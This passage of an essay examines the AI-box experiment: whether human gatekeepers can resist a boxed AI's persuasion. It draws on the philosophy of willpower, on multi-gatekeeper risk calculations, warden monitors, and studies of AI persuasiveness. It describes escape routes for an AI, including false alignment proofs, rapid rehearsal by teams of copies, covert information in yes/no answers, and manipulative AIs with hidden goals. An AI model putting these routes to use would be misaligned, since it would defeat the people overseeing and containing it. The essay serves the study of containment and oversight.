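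Raising the stakes doesn't make the game much more realistic. A player who becomes convinced that the gatekeeper in the story should release the AI can still refuse to keep her own money at risk. For a real gatekeeper, both the danger and the cure would be real, and if she became convinced that release would save thousands of lives, she would have no such reason to refuse.

A real gatekeeper would also face a harder test than these games. The AI player is an ordinary person, and Datawitch, who had thought losing impossible, described Ra as smart and charismatic but "not excessively so". If such people sometimes succeed, a more capable speaker should succeed at least as often under the same rules. But a sealed AI might lack these players' knowledge of the gatekeeper. Tuxedage spent hours learning about SoundLogic beforehand, and Ra lived with Datawitch. An AI with no outside access would know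 only what its makers had given it and what the gatekeeper revealed.

A real AI would have far more time, however. Tarwedge released pinkgothic after two hours and 32 minutes. pinkgothic had said the AI would lose at two and a half hours, but Tarwedge hadn't looked at the clock. Datawitch could have won by stopping at two hours, but gave in at about four. The AI doesn't always win long games, since the anonymous gatekeeper lasted five hours and Leotal reportedly lasted six. But all these gatekeepers could expect their game to end, while a person whose job was to guard an AI would have to go back the next day.

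Some readers remain sure that they would win. One, replying to Datawitch, offered to play as gatekeeper at ten-to-one odds, staking at least $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, with a referee whom both sides accepted. The reader predicted that nobody would take the bet, though an AI player who expected to win more than one game in eleven would profit on average. The offer is weak evidence that the reader would hold out, because SoundLogic, Tarwedge and Datawitch were confident too. But a series of such games, announced in advance with every result published, would give a much better idea of how often gatekeepers lose than the fifteen games now on record.

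## What gatekeeper willpower is and whether one can always say no

A gatekeeper who says she trusts her willpower may mean that she can keep to an intention when she is tempted to drop it, as a smoker does after deciding to quit. She may mean that she won't weigh the AI's arguments at all, however good they sound. She may mean that she has bound herself in advance, for instance by giving away the key, so that what she wants no longer matters. Or she may mean that she can bear the sympathy and distress of reading an AI's plea for its life without giving in.

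People can have self-control without being good at resisting arguments or emotional appeals, and the reverse is also true. Someone who has kept to a strict diet for years may be very open to argument, and may have started the diet because of one. Someone who never gives way in a debate may be unable to watch another person cry. A gatekeeper who has given away the key doesn't need any of these strengths, because they can no longer let the AI out.

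The AI-box games mix belief, intention and resistance to sympathy. Yudkowsky's Person2 tells Person1, the gatekeeper, that he may "resolve to believe whatever you like, as strongly as you like" before they start. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to precommit to keeping the AI in, but a gatekeeper who has only promised herself this can still release it, so her promise is an intention that doesn't bind her. Tuxedage also advises gatekeepers to resist any sympathy for the AI or the person playing it, and never to play against a friend.

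People find it hard to predict how well they would bear distress. One of Tuxedage's readers could not see how chat messages in a role-play could upset anybody. Another had been devastated by novels, but had trouble imagining how anyone could do the same in two hours to a person on guard against it. In the *AI box* thread, a participant thought an AI's plea for its life would persuade some gatekeepers and make others destroy it at once.

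### The argument that one can always refuse

Person1's argument has two premises. The AI can't leave unless the gatekeeper does something, such as typing a command, and she can refuse to do it no matter what she hears. It seems to follow that words alone can't get the AI out.

If we leave aside trickery and technical escape, both premises are plausible. They show that no words can force the gatekeeper to open the box, but not that no words will lead her to open it, which is the assurance she needs. A person with savings can always refuse to lend them to a friend, yet people lend money to friends every day because they have come to think that they should.

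Person2 makes this point when he replies that the AI would make Person1 want to let it out. Person1 would still be able to say no while he was opening the box, but that ability would not help him. The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that ordinary failures of willpower are like this. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he contrasts an athlete who does pull-ups until his muscles give way with a person who breaks a resolution. The athlete could not have continued, whereas the other person usually could have but found it hard and decided to stop resisting, often persuading himself at the same time that he had no good reason to go on.

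Someone who can rebut an AI's arguments at leisure may still be swayed by them in conversation. One participant in the *AI box* thread wrote that for everything an AI might say, somebody can think up a reason for not being swayed, but it doesn't follow that nothing would sway a person who was actually facing an AI. The thread's readers had as long as they liked to find a flaw in each line, and only one of them had to find it. A gatekeeper has to find it herself during the conversation, or refuse without finding it.

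"Always" is also a demanding word. Suppose that a gatekeeper has a 99.9% chance of refusing on any given day. If each day is a fresh risk, her chance of refusing on all of the next thousand days is only about 37%. (If her firmness is a fixed trait that the AI either can or can't overcome, the later days add less risk.)

Person2's reply removes Person1's guarantee, but it doesn't show that an AI could make a determined person want to open the box. That depends on how persuasive the AI is and what kind of resolve it has to overcome.

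### Declining to reconsider

Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later. She shows weakness of will if she unreasonably gives up the resolution because of those desires, and strength of will if she reasonably keeps it. On his account, she keeps it mainly by refusing to reconsider it.

She can still think about her resolution. Holton distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from rehearsing it, which means reminding oneself of it and perhaps of the reasons for it. Reconsidering is riskier because it suspends the resolution while the person decides. He compares reconsidering to taking the bolts off a sluice gate to feel the force of the water, and rehearsing to only inspecting the bolts.

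People mostly lack control over their thoughts, but they can decline to work through a problem that takes several steps. Someone told not to think of the number two will think of it immediately, while someone told not to work out a long multiplication can easily comply. Holton suggests that revising a resolution is more like the multiplication. A gatekeeper can't help understanding an argument for release as she reads it, but she can decline to work out whether it is good enough to justify opening the box.

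Holton argues that refusing to judge an argument can be rational even if the argument might be sound, because people who have this habit generally do better by their own long-term goals. He imagines a god who punishes every correct long division. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or they could avoid long division, which would be inconvenient but sensible. Similarly, a gatekeeper can leave an argument for release unjudged without convincing herself that it is bad.

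This defence has limits. Holton describes a man who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and after one day is far thirstier than he expected. If he carries on, he is being stubborn, because his reason was trivial and his desire to drink is justified. A gatekeeper's reason is serious, but it could stop applying. If researchers found a reliable way to verify that an AI was aligned without the AI's help, and her AI passed, she would be stubborn to refuse even to read the results.

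In a review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet describes the habit that supports ordinary resolutions as not reconsidering them unless one learns something new and relevant. He adds that a person who makes such a resolution expects any later change of mind to be a mistake. A gatekeeper can reasonably expect the same if she thinks an hour with the AI is more likely to mislead than enlighten her.

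Unlike a smoker, who learns nothing new from the next cigarette, a gatekeeper may learn a great deal from an AI. If she reconsiders whenever she hears something new and relevant, the AI can make her reconsider at any time. Holton says that a person who drops a resolution because she has become convinced that its premise was false is not weak-willed, even if her conviction is unreasonable, as long as the temptation itself didn't produce it. So a gatekeeper who opens the box because a false proof has convinced her that the AI is safe may not have been weak-willed, and more willpower in Holton's sense would not have prevented her mistake.

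Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, doubts that resolving not to reconsider works reliably even against ordinary temptation. Holton's book treats a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to reconsider doing it. Liberman argues that whatever undermines one will undermine the other. Temptation makes a person feel that she has a reason to do the tempting thing, and a reason to pursue a goal is also a reason to take the only sensible means to it. If releasing the AI now seems to the gatekeeper to be worth a thousand lives, and she can't sensibly release it without reconsidering, then reconsidering will seem worth just as much. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire to keep the first.

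Holton's partial answer is that declining to reconsider has to be a habit. He thinks a person who is deciding whether to reconsider has already begun to do so. If he is right, a gatekeeper should rely more on long practice than on a firm decision made that morning.

The wording of the resolution may matter too. In *We don't torture*, Holton (2017) examines how moral resolutions overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces, and notes that people usually frame these resolutions in terms of intentional acts such as torture, murder and theft. A gatekeeper could similarly resolve not to open the box. The AI would then have less to argue about than if the gatekeeper had resolved to do whatever is safest, since it could keep disputing what the safest option is.

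### Refusing to weigh the arguments

A gatekeeper who disregards all arguments needs a different defence, because she seems to be ignoring evidence. Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* examines a person who knows something is true and infers that any evidence against it must be misleading. She concludes that she may as well resolve now to ignore such evidence. Suppose knowing something requires at least 95% confidence and she has 96%. Strong contrary evidence should push her below 95%, and then she no longer knows it. She can foresee that ignoring the evidence would then be irrational, and Beddor argues that it is irrational to intend to do what one knows will be irrational. He thinks it is no better to plan to avoid the evidence, for instance by hiring a bodyguard to keep it away.

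A gatekeeper can escape much of this criticism by separating what she believes from what she does. If the AI gives her a real reason to think it is safe, she can raise her estimate from 50% to 70% and still keep the box shut, because her rule requires 99% before she opens it.

She may not even need to raise her estimate. Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes how its author, when young, read Immanuel Velikovsky's elaborate and mistaken histories of the ancient world. The books seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Other cranks were nearly as convincing, and their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and should accept what professors of archaeology believed. He points out that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is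 no evidence that it is true.

This is the pooling problem again, with arguments in place of assurances. It justifies ignoring only the arguments that a gatekeeper can't check, and the habit of ignoring arguments has a drawback. Slate Star Codex concedes that although people without the habit are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. A gatekeeper with the habit will never find out that an AI is aligned, even if the AI can prove it.

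### A gatekeeper or a wall

A gatekeeper who would refuse to release the AI whatever happened doesn't need the power to release it. She could pass questions in and answers out without that power. But if she would open the box for a good enough reason, a misaligned AI can look for a false reason that seems good enough to her. The more readily she responds to good reasons, the more easily bad reasons that resemble them could persuade her.

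The gatekeeper might try to escape the dilemma by accepting only evidence that does not come from the AI. An invented example shows what this could achieve. Half of 1,000 boxed AIs are misaligned, and either kind can persuade her 60% of the time. There is also an independent test that 90% of aligned AIs pass, but only 2% of misaligned ones do.

| How the gatekeeper decides | Aligned AIs released, of 500 | Misaligned AIs released, of 500 |
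|---|---|---|
| She always refuses | 0 | 0 |
| She releases any AI that persuades her | 300 | 300 |
| She follows the test | 450 | 10 |
| She follows the test, but AIs talk her into overruling one failure in ten | 455 | 59 |
| She follows the test, but 40% of misaligned AIs have found a way to pass | 450 | 200 |

Resolve is valuable here because the gatekeeper has a good rule to follow. If the AIs persuade her to ignore one failed result in ten, she frees five more aligned AIs and 49 more misaligned ones. In the last row, she follows the rule perfectly but still releases 200 misaligned AIs because the test is bad.

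Everything then depends on whether the evidence is independent of the AI, and it often won't be. If the gatekeeper watches how the AI behaves, her evidence comes from the AI itself. Records of its training and readings of its internal activity are better, though lie detectors that work on deliberately planted lies may fail on others. The AI can also influence her indirectly, by suggesting what to test or how to interpret a puzzling result. One participant in the *AI box* thread estimated a 99% chance that an AI could write a false proof that he would accept. A proof checker would catch errors in the steps, but somebody would first have to correctly express "this AI is aligned" as a mathematical statement.

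A project could also give the two jobs to different people, so that one talks to the AI but has no key, and the other holds the key but sees only the test results. Yudkowsky's related ideas for future games include a committee that must agree to free the AI and a gatekeeper who is physically able to free it but has no right to. Such arrangements make the keyholder harder for the AI to influence, but it could still do so through other people. The person who talks to it may come to believe in it and argue for its release, and so may anyone its answers have made rich or cured.

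### Stubborn people and clever prisoners

One of Tuxedage's readers proposed a variant of the game: "Find a 2-year old who hates you. Convince them to eat their vegetables." Another agreed that the child is far less intelligent than the adult, yet can resist persuasion through sheer pigheadedness. The more intelligent party doesn't always win an argument, because an argument has no effect on a listener who won't or can't follow it.

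The comparison also shows a drawback of stubbornness, because the child refuses good offers as well as bad ones, and the vegetables would do him good. Stubbornness also doesn't protect him from other tactics, since an adult who can't persuade him may still be able to distract him or hide the vegetables in something he likes.

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an online essay, makes a similar case with prison guards. It argues that Yudkowsky, who talked his way out of several imaginary boxes, probably couldn't talk a prison guard into freeing him within a few hours. Guards seldom let prisoners go, even prisoners more intelligent than themselves. The essay concludes that the gatekeepers in the AI-box games were weak opponents for the AI. It argues that people who have thought a lot about strange AI scenarios, and who readily change their minds when they hear a good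 argument, are the wrong people to guard an AI. It favors people with a simple, sincere morality that they don't examine much, or people selected or trained to resist new arguments, such as prison guards and spies.

The essay's model is Tolkien's hobbits, who resist a corrupting magic ring better than wiser characters do. Sam, for example, wants only a small garden, so the ring can offer him little that he couldn't get without it. A novel isn't evidence about real people, but the idea is sensible. An AI has more to tempt a gatekeeper with if she longs to end disease than if she just wants to finish her shift.

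Another of Tuxedage's readers explained how people who take arguments seriously might go wrong. Keeping the AI in and letting it out both have endless possible consequences, but the AI mentions only the bad consequences of keeping it in and the good ones of letting it out. A listener who weights each of these by its probability and adds them up will believe she has calculated the value of release, when she has counted only the consequences the AI chose. Someone who never learned to reason this way would ignore the calculation.

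But an unreflective gatekeeper has weaknesses of her own. A reader replied that ordinary people would hear different arguments, for example that it is unchristian or illiberal to imprison a being that has done nothing wrong. Even if she is harder to persuade, she might be easier to trick into freeing the AI by accident. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) warns that an action that frees an AI, such as plugging in a cable, can look harmless, especially to people who don't understand its significance.

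Commenters on the Tolkien essay also questioned the comparison with prisons. One pointed out that most prisoners can offer or threaten very little, that a guard who lets one go will almost certainly be caught, and that the prisoner must then spend his life in hiding. Another replied that someone who released an AI might also be arrested, but that the rules of the game let the AI player declare that this won't happen. Prisons also differ from Yudkowsky's box in that a court, not the guard, decides when a prisoner may leave. This may do as much as the guards' stubbornness to explain why they so rarely let prisoners go.

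Babcock and colleagues are cautiously hopeful about choosing gatekeepers. Most security training has to reach everyone in a large company, but only a few people need to deal directly with a boxed AI, so its owners can screen and train them carefully. Those few could still face extremely clever trickery, and the stress of high stakes could lead them to make mistakes. One of them might also release the AI deliberately for ideological reasons.

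The same guidelines propose ways to make the gatekeeper's task easier. The AI's owners could stop it from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, and keep books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship away from it. These restrictions conflict with another aim of safety research, teaching an AI what people value. To serve people, an AI needs to know their preferences, and it could use the same knowledge to manipulate them.

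### What helps people resist

Holton compares willpower to a muscle that tires with use, relying on early experiments on "ego depletion". In one, people who made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolate gave up sooner on a puzzle afterwards. In another, people who suppressed their emotions during a film then squeezed a handgrip for less time. Large replications in 2016 and 2021 found little or no effect, so we have no good reason to think each refusal uses up some of a gatekeeper's willpower. She may still be less reliable when exhausted or unhappy. Holton says reformed alcoholics relapse more often when they are tired, anxious or depressed.

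His idea that people keep resolutions by not reconsidering them doesn't depend on willpower working like a muscle, and he acknowledges that the depletion experiments gave no evidence for his idea. He finds better support in Walter Mischel's studies of young children, who could ring a bell at any time to get one cookie or wait for an adult and get two. Children who could see the cookies did much worse. The best at waiting covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. These methods would be little help to a gatekeeper whose job is to pay attention to the AI.

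Psychologists have also studied ways to help people resist persuasion. *Forewarning* means telling them that somebody will try to change their minds. *Inoculation* means showing them a weak version of an argument along with a rebuttal, to prepare them for a stronger version. Both generally help somewhat against human persuaders. A gatekeeper is already forewarned because she knows why the AI is boxed. Inoculation could prepare her for familiar arguments, but her trainers can rehearse only arguments they have thought of.

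The gatekeeper might do better with an adviser who follows the conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people. Each made four decisions after chatting with an AI: which candidate to hire, how much access to give a coding assistant, which business strategy to present and where to invest. In two of the four chats, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. Half of the design concerned a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send the person private warnings. It could not block anything or see the first AI's reasoning.

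People made the choice the manipulative AI steered them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The first figure overstates the AI's effect because it includes anyone who would have made that choice anyway, but the comparison between the groups is still informative. The warden reduced the AI's success by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file-access task and 38 in the business task. The reduction in the hiring task was 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

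The warden also made people warier of honest AIs, whose success fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it often wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the decision. In the file-access task, people who turned down a justified request usually offered something narrower, such as uploading particular files.

Whether the warnings do more good than harm depends on how many AIs are manipulative. If a bad decision and a missed good one are equally harmful, the study's averages imply that a warden helps overall when more than about 20% of the AIs are manipulative. If a bad decision is ten times as harmful as a missed good one, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A gatekeeper who thinks her AI may well be misaligned, and who fears releasing it far more than delay, should want a warden.

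The warden in the study was a weaker model than the AI it watched. Wachowiak and colleagues explored this further in simulations where AIs also played the human decision-makers. Manipulative AIs succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the AI it was protecting, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Telling the AI in the human role to be sceptical worked fairly well, but several wardens did better.

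These results are encouraging for a gatekeeper because they suggest that an adviser can be useful without matching the AI's intelligence. But they come from everyday decisions, and although some wardens were much weaker than the AI they watched, none faced an AI far more intelligent than any human. The participants also hadn't resolved beforehand to refuse anything. Even with a warden, they made the choice the manipulative AI wanted about three times in ten.

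## How far greater intelligence can overcome a gatekeeper's resolve

People who distrust boxes are usually thinking of a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything. They often say it could persuade anyone of anything, which others who trust boxes find absurd. Both are partly right, because the claim can mean three things, some much stronger than others.

### Three strengths of the persuasion claim

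Taken literally, the claim means the AI could convince anyone of anything. It could persuade a mathematician that two and two make five, or a mother that she has never had a child, just by typing. This seems very unlikely.

It could also mean only that the AI could convince some person of some belief, which advertisers do every day without superintelligence.

The case against boxing requires that the AI could get a gatekeeper to release it even though she knows what she is talking to and has resolved to refuse. Her knowledge and resolve make her harder to persuade than an ordinary listener. But she would have to believe that the AI is aligned, which is a much less strange claim than that two and two make five, and may even be true.

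Many arguments on both sides don't address whether an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to open the box. A gatekeeper might point out that no AI could make her believe the moon is made of cheese, and a skeptic might reply that chatbots have changed voters' minds, but neither fact shows what she would do with the box.

If releasing a misaligned AI would be a catastrophe, even a 5% chance that the gatekeeper gives in is a serious objection to boxing. Some people would hold out, but that doesn't help much if the box's owners can't tell who they are, and players of the AI-box game were bad at predicting their own results.

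### Why a more intelligent speaker might succeed

The most general argument is that a gatekeeper's decisions have physical causes, like everything else. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky (2008) rejects the idea of a ghost in the mind that stands apart from its workings and judges them. He was writing mainly about AIs, but the point applies to people too. If a gatekeeper's resolve is part of the same machinery as her hopes and sympathies, whatever she reads affects that machinery, and an AI that understood it well enough might find words that lead her to open the box.

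The argument is incomplete because something can have causes and still not be movable by words, just as a locked door is a physical system that nobody can open by talking to it.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper to *Thinking inside the box*, gives more specific reasons. An AI might think a thousand times faster than a person, so it could research and rehearse each reply without a noticeable pause. If the gatekeeper took a minute and a half to type a message, the AI would have the equivalent of 25 hours to prepare its reply. It could also work as a team of copies with different skills, sharing information much better than human colleagues do. If one copy began to tire, the team could reload it from a time when it was at its best. The paper compares a boxed AI to a committee of extremely smart and convincing people working together perfectly at high speed.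 It adds that altruism is no defence, since the AI could offer an altruist a world without poverty, disease or war.

All this is a good reason to expect the AI to be more persuasive than any human. It is a weaker reason to expect the AI to overcome the gatekeeper, because that also depends on how hard the gatekeeper is to persuade. Against a resolute enough gatekeeper, even a far better persuader may fail, just as a committee of the world's best chess players can lose from a hopeless position.

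The paper also asks readers to imagine themselves in the AI's place, and says that most people can think of three or four plausible ways out. But these include tricks and traps as well as persuasion. The paper still calls a box that removes the AI's physical ways out "a definite achievement", even if the AI can still talk.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of rehearsing replies in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. At each turn of a political conversation, a language model wrote at least a dozen candidate replies. A second model predicted which reply would change the listener's mind most, and the system sent that one. With two open models, this moved listeners an extra 2.3 points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. With already persuasive models that leading companies had trained heavily, the average gain was about 0.6 points, perhaps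 because their candidate replies were more alike.

### Where persuasion might reach a limit

Yudkowsky's essay also makes a well-known argument that persuasion has a limit. In its example, one component of a mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. Somebody could build an almost identical mind with a little grey man hidden under that component, who climbs out at the crucial moment and sets it to −3 volts. So however good an argument is, some possible mind would reject it. Yudkowsky concludes that the power to compel is "a property of minds that process arguments", not of the arguments themselves.

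This is little comfort to a human gatekeeper, because people are very alike compared with the whole range of possible minds. Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might compel "any neurologically intact human". His example is the argument he uses to get out of the box, though he adds in a footnote that he is joking. To get the grey man's protection, the owners of a box would have to replace the gatekeeper with something that can't be persuaded, such as a wall.

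Limiting the length of messages is more useful, because the owners can enforce the limit. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests allowing the AI to answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Greater intelligence would not enable the AI to give any other answer.

The protection weakens quickly as the messages get longer. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion possible ten-character messages. Most are gibberish, but nobody could vet them all. A thousand yes-or-no answers can also carry as much information as a message of about 210 characters, which is enough for a couple of sentences if somebody decodes them. Even a single "yes" can do harm without any hidden message if the question was whether to build the machine.

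Longer exchanges seem to persuade better. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a single 200-word message written by the same model. With GPT-4.5, a larger model, the difference was 52%.

Greater ability may also bring diminishing gains in persuasion. Across 17 models, the study found that each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. If a model that now moves people by 12 points improved only through more training compute, it would need about 24 more tenfold increases to move them by 50 points, which is far beyond anything people could build.

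The same study gives a good reason not to rely on that sum. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. On the trend, a gap that large would take about 160 times the computing power. Size is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a model is, and a superintelligence would presumably differ from today's models in more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that set hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, but they say only that such limits may restrict further gains. They estimate that the best combination of model, instructions and training they tried would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These estimates reflect what worked in 2025 and don't establish an upper limit.

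Even a real ceiling on the average shift might not protect a gatekeeper. An average shift of 16 points could mean that everybody moves 16 points, or that 16 people in 100 swing from one end of the scale to the other while the rest don't move at all. In the second case, a box with one gatekeeper would fail if she were one of the 16.

### A thousand conversations

A persuader that nearly always fails may still succeed if it can keep trying. A gatekeeper who resists 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of giving in at least once in a thousand conversations. To cut that risk to 1%, she would have to give in only about once in 100,000 conversations. Her employers could instead limit the number of conversations. If she resists 99.9% of the time, a hundred conversations carry a 9.5% risk and ten carry a 1% risk, but with only ten, her employers would lose most of the benefit they built the AI for.

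These figures assume that every conversation carries the same independent risk, but gatekeepers may differ. Suppose 90% of them give in once in 10,000 conversations and the other 10% give in about once in 110. The average is still about one in a thousand, but a gatekeeper chosen at random has a 19% chance of giving in during a thousand conversations. More than half of that risk comes from the weaker 10%. If the owners could identify and reject those people, the risk would fall to 9.5%.

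The risk can also change over the conversations. If the AI learned from its failures and its chance of success doubled every hundred conversations, it would have about an even chance of getting out within the first 300. If the gatekeeper learned instead and the AI's chance halved every hundred, her risk over the whole thousand would be about 18%. Her employers can limit the AI's learning by resetting it after each run, a precaution described in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. This removes the AI's memory of what failed, while the gatekeeper keeps hers.

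There is some evidence that listeners learn to discount an AI's persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), an AI or a human persuader chatted with people taking a ten-question quiz. The AI's influence waned as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues link this to the quiz takers discovering that the AI was unreliable. But they had many chances to notice, because the AI steered them towards the wrong answer about half the time. A gatekeeper would have no such chances with a boxed AI that gave excellent advice until the one occasion that mattered.

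### Ten gatekeepers

The owners could also appoint more gatekeepers. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 10% chance of giving in over the life of the box. If any one of them can release the AI, the chance of a release is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If all ten must agree, the chance is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

The second figure holds only if the gatekeepers' decisions are independent. If the same argument would work on all ten or on none, the chance is 10% whatever the rule. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the AI has a 5% chance of finding an argument that works on everybody, and the rest of each gatekeeper's risk is independent of the others'.

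| How the gatekeepers' weaknesses are related | Any one can release | Six must agree | All ten must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 65% | 0.015% | One in ten billion |
| Half of each one's risk is shared | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| All of it is shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When several people must agree, a small shared weakness outweighs every other factor. In the middle row, requiring all ten votes is no safer than requiring six, and it blocks justified releases more often. Suppose an aligned AI has a sound case for release and each gatekeeper would independently accept it 90% of the time. It would get at least six votes 99.8% of the time but all ten only 35% of the time.

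Research on present AI gives some reason to expect that people share weaknesses. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the person they were talking to, such as age, politics and reasons for holding a view. This increased the shift in opinion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. If a model does nearly as well knowing nothing about its listener, what moves one person probably tends to move others. But the study measured average shifts of opinion, so it doesn't show whether the same argument would persuade ten people who had resolved to refuse.

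Committee members whom the AI has persuaded may also win over the others. The owners can reduce this risk by choosing members who think differently from one another and having them vote without conferring. However, they can't control other people's boxes. If ten companies each have one box and one gatekeeper, the "any one can release" column applies, however strict each of them is.

### Present AI against skilled human persuaders

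Some experimental evidence now supports the claim that a more capable AI would be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

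| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI itself moved people by about 13 or 14 points, depending on the analysis. It led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points when the researchers compared them only with the AI in their own experiment. The debaters were about as good as human persuaders in this format get. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual persuader's estimated effect was above the AI's, and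 the highest was 9.9 points, from a coached debater.

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The tool also showed them how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

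The AI tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human speed and message length. It normally replied in under a second with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation, down from 37.

A slow, narrow channel reduced the AI's effect by about four points without anyone having to judge what it wrote, which is useful to anyone designing a box, but more than nine points remained. The slowed AI was also only as limited as a champion debater at a keyboard, and a superintelligence held to 50 words might not be.

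Among people who had opposed the position their partner argued for, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Some of these people would have switched sides anyway, since those near the middle of a scale don't always give the same answer twice, but that is also true of the people who talked to humans.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by nearly 7 pence per person and the AI by 21 pence.

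Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers asked 2,782 listeners for their views again five to ten months after the conversation (median ten). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

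The fading of persuasion helps only if the gatekeeper has to wait before opening the box. Her employers could therefore require her to confirm a decision to release the AI a month later, without talking to it in the meantime. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. This delay would remove much of the AI's influence, but it would also hold back an aligned AI for a month. The gatekeeper might also forget a sound argument, so she should have the evidence in writing.

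In a separate study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that AI had a similar advantage over political advertising. In their first experiment, conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate at state colleges by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because the video lasted under a minute and couldn't respond to viewers' objections. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok the least.

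Chen and colleagues disagree with Hackenburg and colleagues about why AI persuades. In 2026, Hackenburg's team found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for about 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between their groups of persuaders, and both of their studies point to the quantity of information. But when Chen's team told models to rely on facts and evidence, Claude and Grok became more persuasive while GPT-5's effect fell from 20 percentage points to 11. Because researchers don't yet agree on what makes a chatbot persuasive, they are poorly placed to predict how persuasive a far better one could be.

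### Listeners who don't notice false claims

A gatekeeper may not be able to sense when the AI is feeding her falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, listeners rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

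This is probably the most worrying number in the study for a gatekeeper. But it covers all false claims, including honest errors, and a listener might have been better at detecting deliberate lies.

False claims don't seem to make AI more persuasive, although the 2025 study found that persuasiveness and inaccuracy tended to go together. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When they told a different model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, an AI that never said anything false could still be very persuasive, and a gatekeeper with a perfect lie detector would need nearly as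 much resolve as one without it.

The quiz experiment measured the effects of true and false advice separately. Quiz takers chose between two answers to each question and earned money for correct ones. Their partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading them, was randomly assigned to argue for the correct or the wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers chose the correct answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a person did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a person did.

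About half of the advice was wrong, so these figures imply that quiz takers got roughly 71% of the questions right with Claude and 75% with a human. They did slightly worse with Claude because its greater persuasiveness hurt them more when its advice was wrong than it helped them when its advice was right. Some would have chosen the wrong answer without any persuader, so the 45.7% figure doesn't measure how many Claude misled.

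Most people still avoided the wrong answer, which is encouraging, and Liu and colleagues had told them that the advice might not be helpful. But these people often already knew something about the question. A gatekeeper who asks about a drug no human could have designed has much less knowledge to check the AI's advice against.

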